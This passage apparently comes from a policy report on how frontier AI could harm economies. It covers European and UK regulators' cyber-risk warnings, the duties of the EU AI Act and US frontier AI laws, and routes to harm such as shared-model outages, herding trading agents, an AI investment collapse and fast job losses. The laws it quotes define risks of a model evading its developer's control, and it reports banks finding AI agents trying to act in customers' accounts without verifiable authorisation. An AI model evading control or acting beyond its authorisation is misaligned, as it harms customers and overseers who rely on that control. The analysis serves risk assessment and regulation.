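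The ESRB offers three scenarios "without any implied likelihood" instead of estimates. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to rob smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Authorities have to wind up or rescue one bank, several cryptocurrency companies are ruined, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In the second, foreign intelligence services gain lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months, and EU firms lose business to foreign competitors who know their plans. In the third, a hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems simultaneously, spreads false information to increase the panic, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in.

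Only the third scenario clearly fits the definition of systemic risk that international bodies gave the G20 in 2009, which requires both a disruption of financial services and potentially serious harm to the wider economy. In the second, the financial system keeps working throughout. The third also happens only if intelligence analysts misjudge the attacker's targets, EU institutions have no comparable model, and backup arrangements can't cope. The ESRB describes the result as severe damage to the financial sector but doesn't describe what would follow. An authority responsible for a whole economy would still need to work out how long payments would stop, which businesses would run out of cash, and how many people would go unpaid.

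None of this makes the warning unjustified, since a financial authority that waited for AI-assisted banking crises to occur would be too late to prevent the first one. But the ESRB hasn't measured the risk. It has a well-reasoned account of how harm could occur and good evidence that one of the causes is growing, which supports a narrower conclusion than the word "severe" may suggest.

### From a warning to instructions for banks

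The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. Neither is legally binding, but recommendations require a response. Under Regulation 1092/2010, which established the ESRB, a recommendation must set a timetable, and the authorities it addresses must report what they have done or justify doing nothing ("act or explain"). If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments are represented.

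A warning identifies a danger without imposing a duty to act or explain. The ESRB based this one on Articles 16 and 18 of the regulation, which cover issuing and publishing warnings. It didn't invoke Article 17, which contains that duty. The ESRB urged supervisors to ensure that important payment and settlement systems are well protected, and urged financial firms to review their defences, but it set no deadline.

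In December 2021 the ESRB issued a recommendation, which is a stronger instrument than a warning, that European authorities develop a joint response to major cross-border cyber incidents. They set up a coordination framework as a result. The ESRB could be specific then because it knew what it wanted them to build. In 2026 it believed that no fully effective way to reduce the risk existed yet, which may be why it issued a warning instead.

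The ECB made specific demands of banks on the day the general warning came out. Its chief banking supervisor wrote to the heads of the eurozone's largest banks (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The letter went to all 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each bank had until 31 October to submit a plan setting out measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines.

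Buch wanted the plans to start with systems exposed to the internet, and to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders, and checks on whether suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, banks were to replace outdated systems, limit how far an intruder could move through their networks, and rehearse their recovery. Buch also told them to fix the problems supervisors had already found in inspections and in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

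The ECB planned to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The comparison could reveal common dependencies, but Buch didn't specifically ask each bank to list the AI models it uses, so the ECB may need other records to identify them.

Banks objected more to the workload than to the assessment of the risk. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), an industry body, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks on banks' systems, and to cancel an annual questionnaire on IT risk, so that specialists could concentrate on frontier AI. Buch postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. Inspections take up the time of people who would otherwise be repairing systems, but they also let supervisors check whether the repairs work.

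In August the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, extended the message to other financial firms. They told them to set up arrangements "without delay" to manage the risk of AI-assisted incidents, as described in Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

The ECB reported in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with eurozone finance ministers on 9 November, that it was "now assessing" the plans and would share good practice with the industry. It has not yet published overall findings from them, but its annual review of banks gives some idea of the starting point. Supervisors found weaknesses in cyber security or IT at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*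 (Walker, 2026). The review doesn't show what share of those weaknesses a frontier model could exploit, but it makes the ESRB's concern about slow defenders more credible.

Banks can't fully address AI-related cyber risk themselves, because other companies write most of their software. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A day later, *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (iefimerida, 2026) reported that the ESRB had issued another warning, this time about a possible "triple shock" to European finance from cyberattacks and AI.

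### How other financial authorities compare

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council look for threats to whole financial systems. Their powers differ. The committee's come from the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, the board's from its charter, and the council's from the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

| Body | Main formal powers | Regular assessments |
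|---|---|---|
| European Systemic Risk Board | Warnings, and recommendations on which authorities must act or explain | Every quarter |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Binding directions to regulators on certain financial tools, and recommendations on other matters | *Financial Stability Report*, twice a year |
| Financial Stability Board (international) | No binding powers; works through reports, letters and reviews by members | Reports to the G20 through the year |
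| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | Can place certain non-bank firms under Federal Reserve supervision and make recommendations to regulators | Annual report to Congress |

The Financial Policy Committee can act more directly than the ESRB because it sits inside the Bank of England, which supervises Britain's banks. It publishes its view of the risks and its response to them in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), whose latest edition came out on 26 November. However, its binding directions concern matters such as bank capital and mortgage lending. On cyber risk, it has to rely mainly on recommendations and the Bank's ordinary supervision.

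British authorities assessed frontier AI slightly before the ESRB did. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said jointly that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to plan for the risks, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bank issued another report on the subject on 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*. It has also examined AI financing and autonomous agents, and plans a stress test for 2027.

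The Financial Stability Board can't give binding orders, so it relies on persuading its members, which are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, Bailey ranked AI-driven cyberattacks above every other threat to financial stability because AI changes their speed, scale and economics. The board also stressed the importance of patching, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*.

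Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chairs the US council, whose members include the heads of the main financial regulators. In the council's December 2025 annual report, he announced a working group on AI that would look for ways to make the financial system more resilient as well as watch for risks. Bessent wrote this months before the models that alarmed the ESRB appeared, so the different emphasis doesn't necessarily mean the council disagrees with the ESRB.

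European, British and international authorities reached their agreement less independently than it seems. Bailey leads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, the ECB belongs to the ESRB, and the ESRB draws on tests by a British government institute. If those tests overstated what the models could do against a real bank, several authorities could make the same mistake.

Some of these bodies describe the danger in more measured terms than others, though none calls it overstated. The ESRB writes of a "paradigm shift". Buch considers the change lasting, but told banks that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" and mainly make existing ones faster and larger. In the spring, Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) concluded that advances in AI and other technologies would require "at least a partial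 reassessment" of existing cyber defences.

The difference affects what a regulator should do first. If most attacks exploit known weaknesses, banks can remove much of the danger by closing the gaps their supervisors have already found. If models mainly exploit flaws nobody knew about, attackers will sometimes break into even well-run banks, and the regulator should put more effort into backup payment systems and rapid recovery.

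## What frontier AI laws require to be assessed, and where economic harm falls outside

Bank supervisors can order a bank to repair its systems, but they don't supervise the companies that build AI models. Frontier AI laws require those companies to assess certain risks from their own models. A regulator responsible for a whole economy could save a lot of work by reusing these assessments. How much it can reuse depends on which harms the laws require developers to consider, and the laws deal mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

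### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

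The definition doesn't exclude economic harm or set a minimum loss, so a shock to jobs or production in several member states could probably count as harm to society as a whole. The condition that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities is harder to meet. If a developer's servers fail and thousands of firms lose their AI assistant for a week, the damage depends on how many customers the model has. Losing an older, weaker model with as many customers would do much the same damage, so the developer could argue that the outage doesn't meet the condition. That argument would be harder to make about mass layoffs, because a weaker model couldn't have done the work of the people who lost their jobs.

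### What the Code of Practice asks of a developer

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories carry out a full assessment of each model at least before they put it on the market. As is usual in risk management, they identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them and start again.

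Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory must also list other risks that its model could create, drawing on examples in an appendix. These examples include economic security, along with critical infrastructure, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes. The signatory then examines each risk and decides which are systemic.

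Every signatory therefore has to consider economic security, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind and assess it no further. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must describe how it identified risks. The Code requires the signatory to justify why it identified the risks it did, but doesn't explicitly require it to explain why it left others out.

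A signatory that does find a systemic risk to economic security must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers customers' questions at 40% of the EU's banks. The developer would write a scenario, such as the model quoting wrong account balances for three days. It would collect outside information from incident records and expert interviews, test how often the model makes such mistakes, and work out how those mistakes would cause harm. Then it would estimate probability and severity. The Code accepts either a word such as "moderate" or a range, so the developer might estimate a 1–3% chance of the scenario occurring in a year and damage of €200 million to €500 million if it did. It could release the model only if it judged the risk acceptable with a margin for error.

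The Code is more flexible about acceptance criteria for economic security than for the four specified risks. For those four, signatories have to define tiers based on what a model can do, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. For any other risk, they may choose different criteria if tiers don't suit it. In the banking example, a sensible rule might be that no more than a tenth of banks may rely on the model without a backup. But the developer might not know which banks have a backup. The Code covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them, and developers are expected to document those systems only as far as they know about them.

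The Code's incident-reporting rules leave a similar gap. A signatory must report within two days if its model led to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A payment network outage that is fixed after a week might not count as irreversible. If attackers caused the outage, the signatory would probably have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. If an ordinary fault caused it, the signatory might have to report it only if it also did serious harm to property, and would then have 15 days to do so.

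### Economic security in developers' own frameworks

Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five frameworks published between April and September 2025 with the Code. None of the five had a separate risk category for economic security. Anthropic's priorities, for example, were weapons and AI that does AI research by itself, while Meta's were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

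Two of the companies, OpenAI and xAI, did set thresholds for economic damage. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it applied this test only to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks could have met the test, but a slow loss of clerical jobs that did as much economic damage would not have fallen under any of the three categories.

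These frameworks are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what developers assess now. The Code also requires signatories to publish a summary of a model's assessment only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore consider economic security as a risk, reject it, and tell only the AI Office how it had identified risks. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, whose models European firms may also use.

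### Three state laws and a federal bill

California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which it later amended, and Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that law on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York has delayed enforcement of its law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

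All three laws use virtually the same definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
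- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, uses the same thresholds and adds cyber weapons to the first item. It would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this provision is aimed at these three laws. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so Illinois could presumably require its banks to keep a backup for any model they depend on.

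The table is based on the text of the bill and of New York's law, the copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that passed the first chamber. Every developer the table covers has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | Harm threshold | Developers with the main duties | Who assesses | Duty to report serious incidents |
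|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer, which must explain how it uses outside assessors | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Same | Same | Same | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Same | Same | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and attorney general |
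| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, with a yearly outside audit; licensed assessors also review the largest developers at least every six months | Within 72 hours, to a new official in the Commerce Department |

Under the bill, licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate, while Illinois's auditors check whether a developer has followed the rules. The bill defines the largest developers as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

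The bill would also give the government earlier warning of some economic threats. Under the state laws, a developer generally has to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it results in death, injury, or a catastrophe as defined above. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model and any loss of control. If a criminal gang stole a model in March but did not attack a bank until June, a report in March would give the bank time to prepare.

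President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had broader wording than the later state laws. It covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, "national economic security" or public health and safety. Its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, so it isn't clear what the economic phrase would have added in practice. The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the states later used the same figure but left out "national economic security".

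The future of the state laws is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, but also the federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG considers it unclear whether the three laws will face a challenge under a later executive order, EO 14365.

### A market crash, mass layoffs and a payments outage

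Three invented events show how much economic harm these definitions leave out.

Suppose hundreds of investment firms trade with the same AI model. The model misreads a news report, the firms all sell at once, and shares lose $300 billion in value. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude lost equity value from damage to property, so none of the $300 billion counts. A crash in government bonds is harder to classify, because bonds are not equity and the laws cover intangible property. But selling bonds is neither a cyberattack nor a crime. The crash could qualify only if the model had done something else the laws list, such as evading its user's control by trading beyond its limits, and if a court accepted a fall in price as damage to property.

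In the second case, companies across a country replace 400,000 office workers with AI agents over 18 months. This fails almost every part of the test because there is no single incident, future wages are not usually property, and the agents are doing what their users want. A larger number of job losses would not change this. A developer could comply fully with all four texts without considering employment, even though job losses may be its model's largest effect on household incomes.

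In the third case, card payments stop for a week. If the cause is a faulty update to a model that screens payments for fraud, the outage falls outside the definition whatever it costs, because the model has done none of the three things on the list. If an AI agent attacks the payment network on its own, its conduct is on the list, and whether the event meets the definition depends on how much property is lost. Suppose the week costs $2.4 billion, of which $2.1 billion is sales that shops never make and $300 million is stolen money, spoiled goods and damaged equipment. The $300 million alone is too small, so the event qualifies only if lost sales also count as damage to or loss of property. None of the four texts specifies whether they do.

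The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and they cover help with weapons only if the weapons are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. They therefore seem to exclude an attack by a gang that uses a model to write its tools but directs the attack itself, even if it did $5 billion of damage. The European Systemic Risk Board is worried about a similar scenario. The FRONTIER Act would cover the gang if its tools counted as a cyber weapon and the model's help wasn't publicly available, but the bill's list of definitions doesn't include "cyber weapon".

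Attacks can also add up to a very large loss without any one of them reaching the threshold. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but each would do only 0.5% of the damage needed to reach the threshold.

The AI Act could treat some of these events differently. It has no minimum loss, no exclusion for equity and no rule about single incidents, so a developer that follows the Code might have to analyse the layoffs in full. The developer could still argue that the faulty update isn't a risk specific to advanced capabilities. A technical failure in a widely used service is the most ordinary of the three events, yet it is among the easiest for a developer to leave out in both jurisdictions.

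### Models below the compute threshold

A developer's duties also depend on how much computing it used to train a model. A company that trains efficiently could build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The state laws would still treat that company as a frontier developer if it had trained even one other model above the threshold. But its framework and published risk assessments have to cover only its frontier models, which excludes any model below the threshold, even one among the most capable in the world. The laws count later fine-tuning toward the threshold along with the original training, so some models could cross it when their developer updates them.

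The gap will probably grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a certain level of capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and that this number halves each year. In one year, such a model would no longer exceed the threshold. In two, it would need only 5 × 10^25 operations, still well above the EU's figure of 10^25. The EU also relies less on its figure, because the AI Act uses it only to presume high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

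California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether legislators should change the definition of a frontier model. The law requires the department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can check. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because outsiders have to rely largely on estimates or on the developer's own figures.

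The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it could spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that developers train efficiently. Officials would have to consider efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but if they decided it was too high, they could only ask Congress to lower it.

Compute, even when measured accurately, is a poor indicator of how much an economy depends on a model. A modest model that runs the payroll for half of a country's employers could do more economic damage than a far more powerful one that only a few laboratories use. The criteria financial authorities use to judge an institution's importance would be better suited to assessing this dependence.

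### Whether the definitions should be wider

There are good reasons to define the harm narrowly. A developer can test whether its model can break into a computer network, but not how many clerks its customers will dismiss. Those decisions also depend on wages, interest rates and demand, so a court would struggle to show that one model caused them. Clear limits matter more when penalties are high, and under the FRONTIER Act a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Excluding equity losses is also reasonable in many cases. Few people would call it a catastrophe if competition from a new model cost investors in rival software companies $50 billion.

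Narrow laws may also be easier to pass. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, partly over concerns that it was too broadly written, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade association. The law firm Akerman estimates that Illinois's law applies to perhaps a dozen companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

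The case against narrow definitions is that they leave important economic risks unassessed. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act make nobody responsible for the harms they exclude. A fault in one model could stop payments in several countries, but the developer doesn't have to consider that risk. Developers also have information that others can't easily get, such as how many banks and hospitals use a model and when the developer plans to withdraw it.

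Much of this disagreement concerns legal responsibility more than information. It would be unfair to penalise a developer for failing to predict layoffs at other companies, but fair to ask how many customers it has in each critical sector, or how long it could keep serving them if a data centre failed. A legislature could keep the narrow definition for penalties and add a separate duty to give such facts to the authority that assesses risks to the economy. Until a legislature does this, that authority will find developers' assessments most useful on cyberattacks and will have to rely mostly on other evidence to study outages, market crashes and job losses.

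## Identifying the routes from frontier AI to economic harm

An authority that can't rely on developers' assessments has to draw up its own list of risks. Useful entries describe routes, which are chains of events leading from a feature of frontier AI to a loss that households or firms would notice. "Financial crisis" and "powerful models" are poor entries because the first leaves out the cause and the second leaves out the harm.

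### Building the list

An assessor can build a route by starting from what a model can do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each route into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and where possible treats the model's capability as the hazard. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws is a hazard, an attack that stops a payment network is an event, and the sales that shops lose are a consequence. The assessor then looks for second-order effects. Chin gives the example of mass unemployment, which might lead to political instability, and notes that researchers often neglect such effects.

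This method can only find routes that begin with a capability. Chin's six catastrophic risks, for example, range from weapons to geopolitics but don't include a collapse in AI investment. The assessor therefore also has to start from functions an economy can't do without, such as payments, wages, credit and electricity, and work backward to what each one needs every day and who supplies it.

Suppose that employers in a country pay their staff through three payroll companies, all of which use the same AI model to calculate tax. The model runs in one cloud provider's data centres, and its developer borrows money to cover its costs. Wages could stop if the model has a fault, the data centres go down, or a bank refuses to renew the developer's loan. An assessor who starts from the model's capabilities would probably consider the fault but overlook the loan.

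Chin also describes dimensions on which AI risks differ, which are useful for checking a list of routes for gaps. Harm can be deliberate or accidental, so if every route on the list involves an attacker, the assessor has probably overlooked accidents. Harm can also come from a model that does its job badly or one that does it very well, and from a single agent or several that interact.

Double counting is the opposite mistake. Suppose a technical fault, a foreign government's order and a cyberattack could each stop card payments for three days, at a cost of €300 million, and that their annual chances are 3%, 1% and 2%. The expected loss is about 6% of €300 million, or €18 million a year. If somebody adds "payments outage" to the list as a fourth route with a 6% chance, the total doubles to €36 million, although the country faces the same outages. Naming each route after the event that starts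 it, and treating the outage as a shared consequence, helps prevent this.

Cyberattack, which the European Systemic Risk Board has already analysed in detail, is one route. Six others deserve a place on most lists.

### A shared model fails or disappears

If many firms depend on a model that develops a fault, goes offline or disappears from the market, their customers can't simply go to a competitor, because the competitor has the same problem. An outage causes this problem within minutes, while subtle errors could do damage for weeks.

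The Bank of England found in November 2026 that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, has also pointed to financial firms' reliance on a few technology vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). One AI provider, Anthropic, has already ended some EU institutions' access to its latest models, though on a small scale.

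In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula banks use to estimate loan losses to explain why a shared model differs from an ordinary supplier. The expected harm from one AI agent is the probability that it does something harmful, multiplied by the severity of the harm and by its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. Independent mistakes tend to average out across a large group of agents, but a fault in their shared model does not.

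An invented example shows the size of the effect. Each bank's AI system has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If failures are independent, an average of 14% of the systems fail in the worst 1% of years in a group of ten banks, but only about 2% in a group of a thousand. If all the banks use one model with a 1% chance of failing, every bank's system fails in the worst 1% of years, however many banks there are.

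Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this part of the risk. However, their strongest results concern irreversible harm and assume that no review can intercept the harmful action. These conditions fit a payment that can't be recalled much better than a chatbot outage that is fixed within hours. The numbers in their model are also illustrative, and they leave calibration with data on real use to others.

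The best reason for doubt is that firms may not yet rely on these models for anything vital. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank that uses a model to draft emails can manage without it for a week. Limited use is a reason to expect small losses now, but that reason will weaken as firms give the models more important work.

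### Agents that react alike

An AI agent that trades shares or moves money can act on a signal within seconds. Agents built on the same model may all sell on the same news, then treat the falling price as another reason to sell. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that agents could cause a "market meltdown" in this way. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) explains that agents could do this by behaving identically, even if each behaved rationally.

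The same thing could happen to bank deposits. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of financial strain and move their owners' savings automatically. For example, a bank might be able to raise €2 billion in cash at short notice and hold €4 billion in deposits from nervous customers. If the customers made the withdrawals themselves, they might take out €400 million a day, which would give the bank five days to arrange emergency funding. If their agents withdrew all €4 billion in an hour, the bank would run out of cash before it could arrange that funding.

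Payments raise a further problem. The Bank of England cites International Monetary Fund research on the tension between AI systems, whose output is partly probabilistic, and payment systems, which must produce definite and legally certain results. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, somebody has to fund the reversal, and it isn't clear who is liable. Barr reported that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. Some institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access.

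The best evidence on adoption is a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter gives the share of respondents using agents at each level of independence:

- 80% had agents that support decisions made by people
- 46% had agents that can act within set restrictions
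- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy

These figures measure how many firms use agents, not how much money the agents control. A large bank whose agent manages billions and a small broker whose agent books meeting rooms could both be among the 22%. A supervisor would need to know what the agents control before drawing any conclusion about markets.

The main objection to this route is that autonomous trading hardly exists yet. The Bank of England reported in July that trading firms mostly use more autonomous systems for research, coding and other lower-risk work, and Barr said much the same in November. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later Hall warned that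 trading agents, if firms used them, could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for investors to find a buyer or seller (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Because few real cases exist, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are using Project Logos to observe AI agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project could show whether agents built on the same model sell at the same time, and whether giving them different instructions is enough to prevent it. It can't show how real firms would behave, since many would limit their agents' trades and some would profit by trading against the majority.

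### A collapse in AI investment

In 2025, AI companies began to need more money for data centres and chips than their businesses generated, and turned to investors and lenders for the rest. If customers then spend less on AI than investors expect, shares fall, lenders charge more, and companies cancel construction. Funds that have lost money on AI sell other assets, and businesses with no connection to AI find it harder to borrow. This can happen even if no model malfunctions and nobody misuses one. Share prices could fall in days, but the effects on credit and output would probably take months.

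The five largest builders of AI data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of the bonds issued worldwide by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Chipmakers and data-centre operators have issued bonds as well, and the industry as a whole is borrowing more than the British government.

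The Bank also puts the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this figure adds up what the companies owe or might have to pay, including leases, promised purchases and guarantees. It is not a forecast of losses. Many of these obligations don't appear on the companies' balance sheets, which makes it harder for a lender to see how much a borrower already owes.

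Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and its shares rise, although no outside customer has paid for anything. This is fine if customers later buy enough of the developer's services. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its best customer. The Bank of England described AI financing in November as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

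Borrowers could also still be repaying loans years after their data centres stop earning money. Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and facilities and lasts more than ten years, but a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it can't support the latest chips. The chips themselves have short and uncertain lives.

In July the Bank of England published a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profitability. US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that comes from higher corporate borrowing costs and just over a third from the fall in share prices, so an assessor who watched only the stock market would miss most of the harm.

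The scenario also gives the best reason for doubt. UK banks had already passed stress tests based on more severe recessions, so the Bank expected them to cope. Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and low debts for their size. In November, companies in the Nasdaq index of American shares lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week, then recovered part of it, with little effect on other markets.

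In the scenario, government bond markets keep working normally. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure too. By November it was more concerned about this, because energy prices, government debt and AI financing were all causing strain, and it thought several weaknesses could turn into losses at once. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Governor Andrew Bailey has also said AI investment is helping the British economy hold up better than expected. Britain would lose that support in a collapse even if every bank survived.

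### Job losses faster than people and tax systems can adjust

Employers adopt AI that does part of their staff's work, then hire fewer people or lay some off. Economies have absorbed such changes before, so the main danger is speed. If workers lose jobs faster than they can retrain or move, households cut their spending and other businesses suffer. Governments also lose tax revenue, because most collect more from wages than from the profits that replace them.

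Suppose 100,000 workers each pay €14,000 a year in taxes and social contributions. If they lose their jobs and each receives €16,000 a year in benefits, the government is €3 billion a year worse off. Their former employers gain €2 billion a year in profit and pay a quarter of it in tax, so the government recovers €500 million. If the employers instead pay most of that €2 billion to a foreign AI company, the government recovers less.

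The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The Stanford economists used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared employees of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

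Other studies have found much less. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked their answers to official employment records. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025) examined the mix of occupations across the US economy and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

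These results are compatible. If employers stop hiring junior staff but keep their existing workers, young applicants could suffer while most workers notice no difference. A 13% fall in employment among young people in the most exposed occupations would also have little effect on total employment. If this group made up 2% of the workforce, for instance, total employment would fall by about 0.3%.

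The strongest doubt about the American result is whether AI caused it. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and those cuts also hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some officials expect AI to change jobs more than it destroys them. Barr argued in February 2026 that it may help employees with complex tasks instead of replacing them, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Barr Says Firms Using AI Are Moving Staff*.

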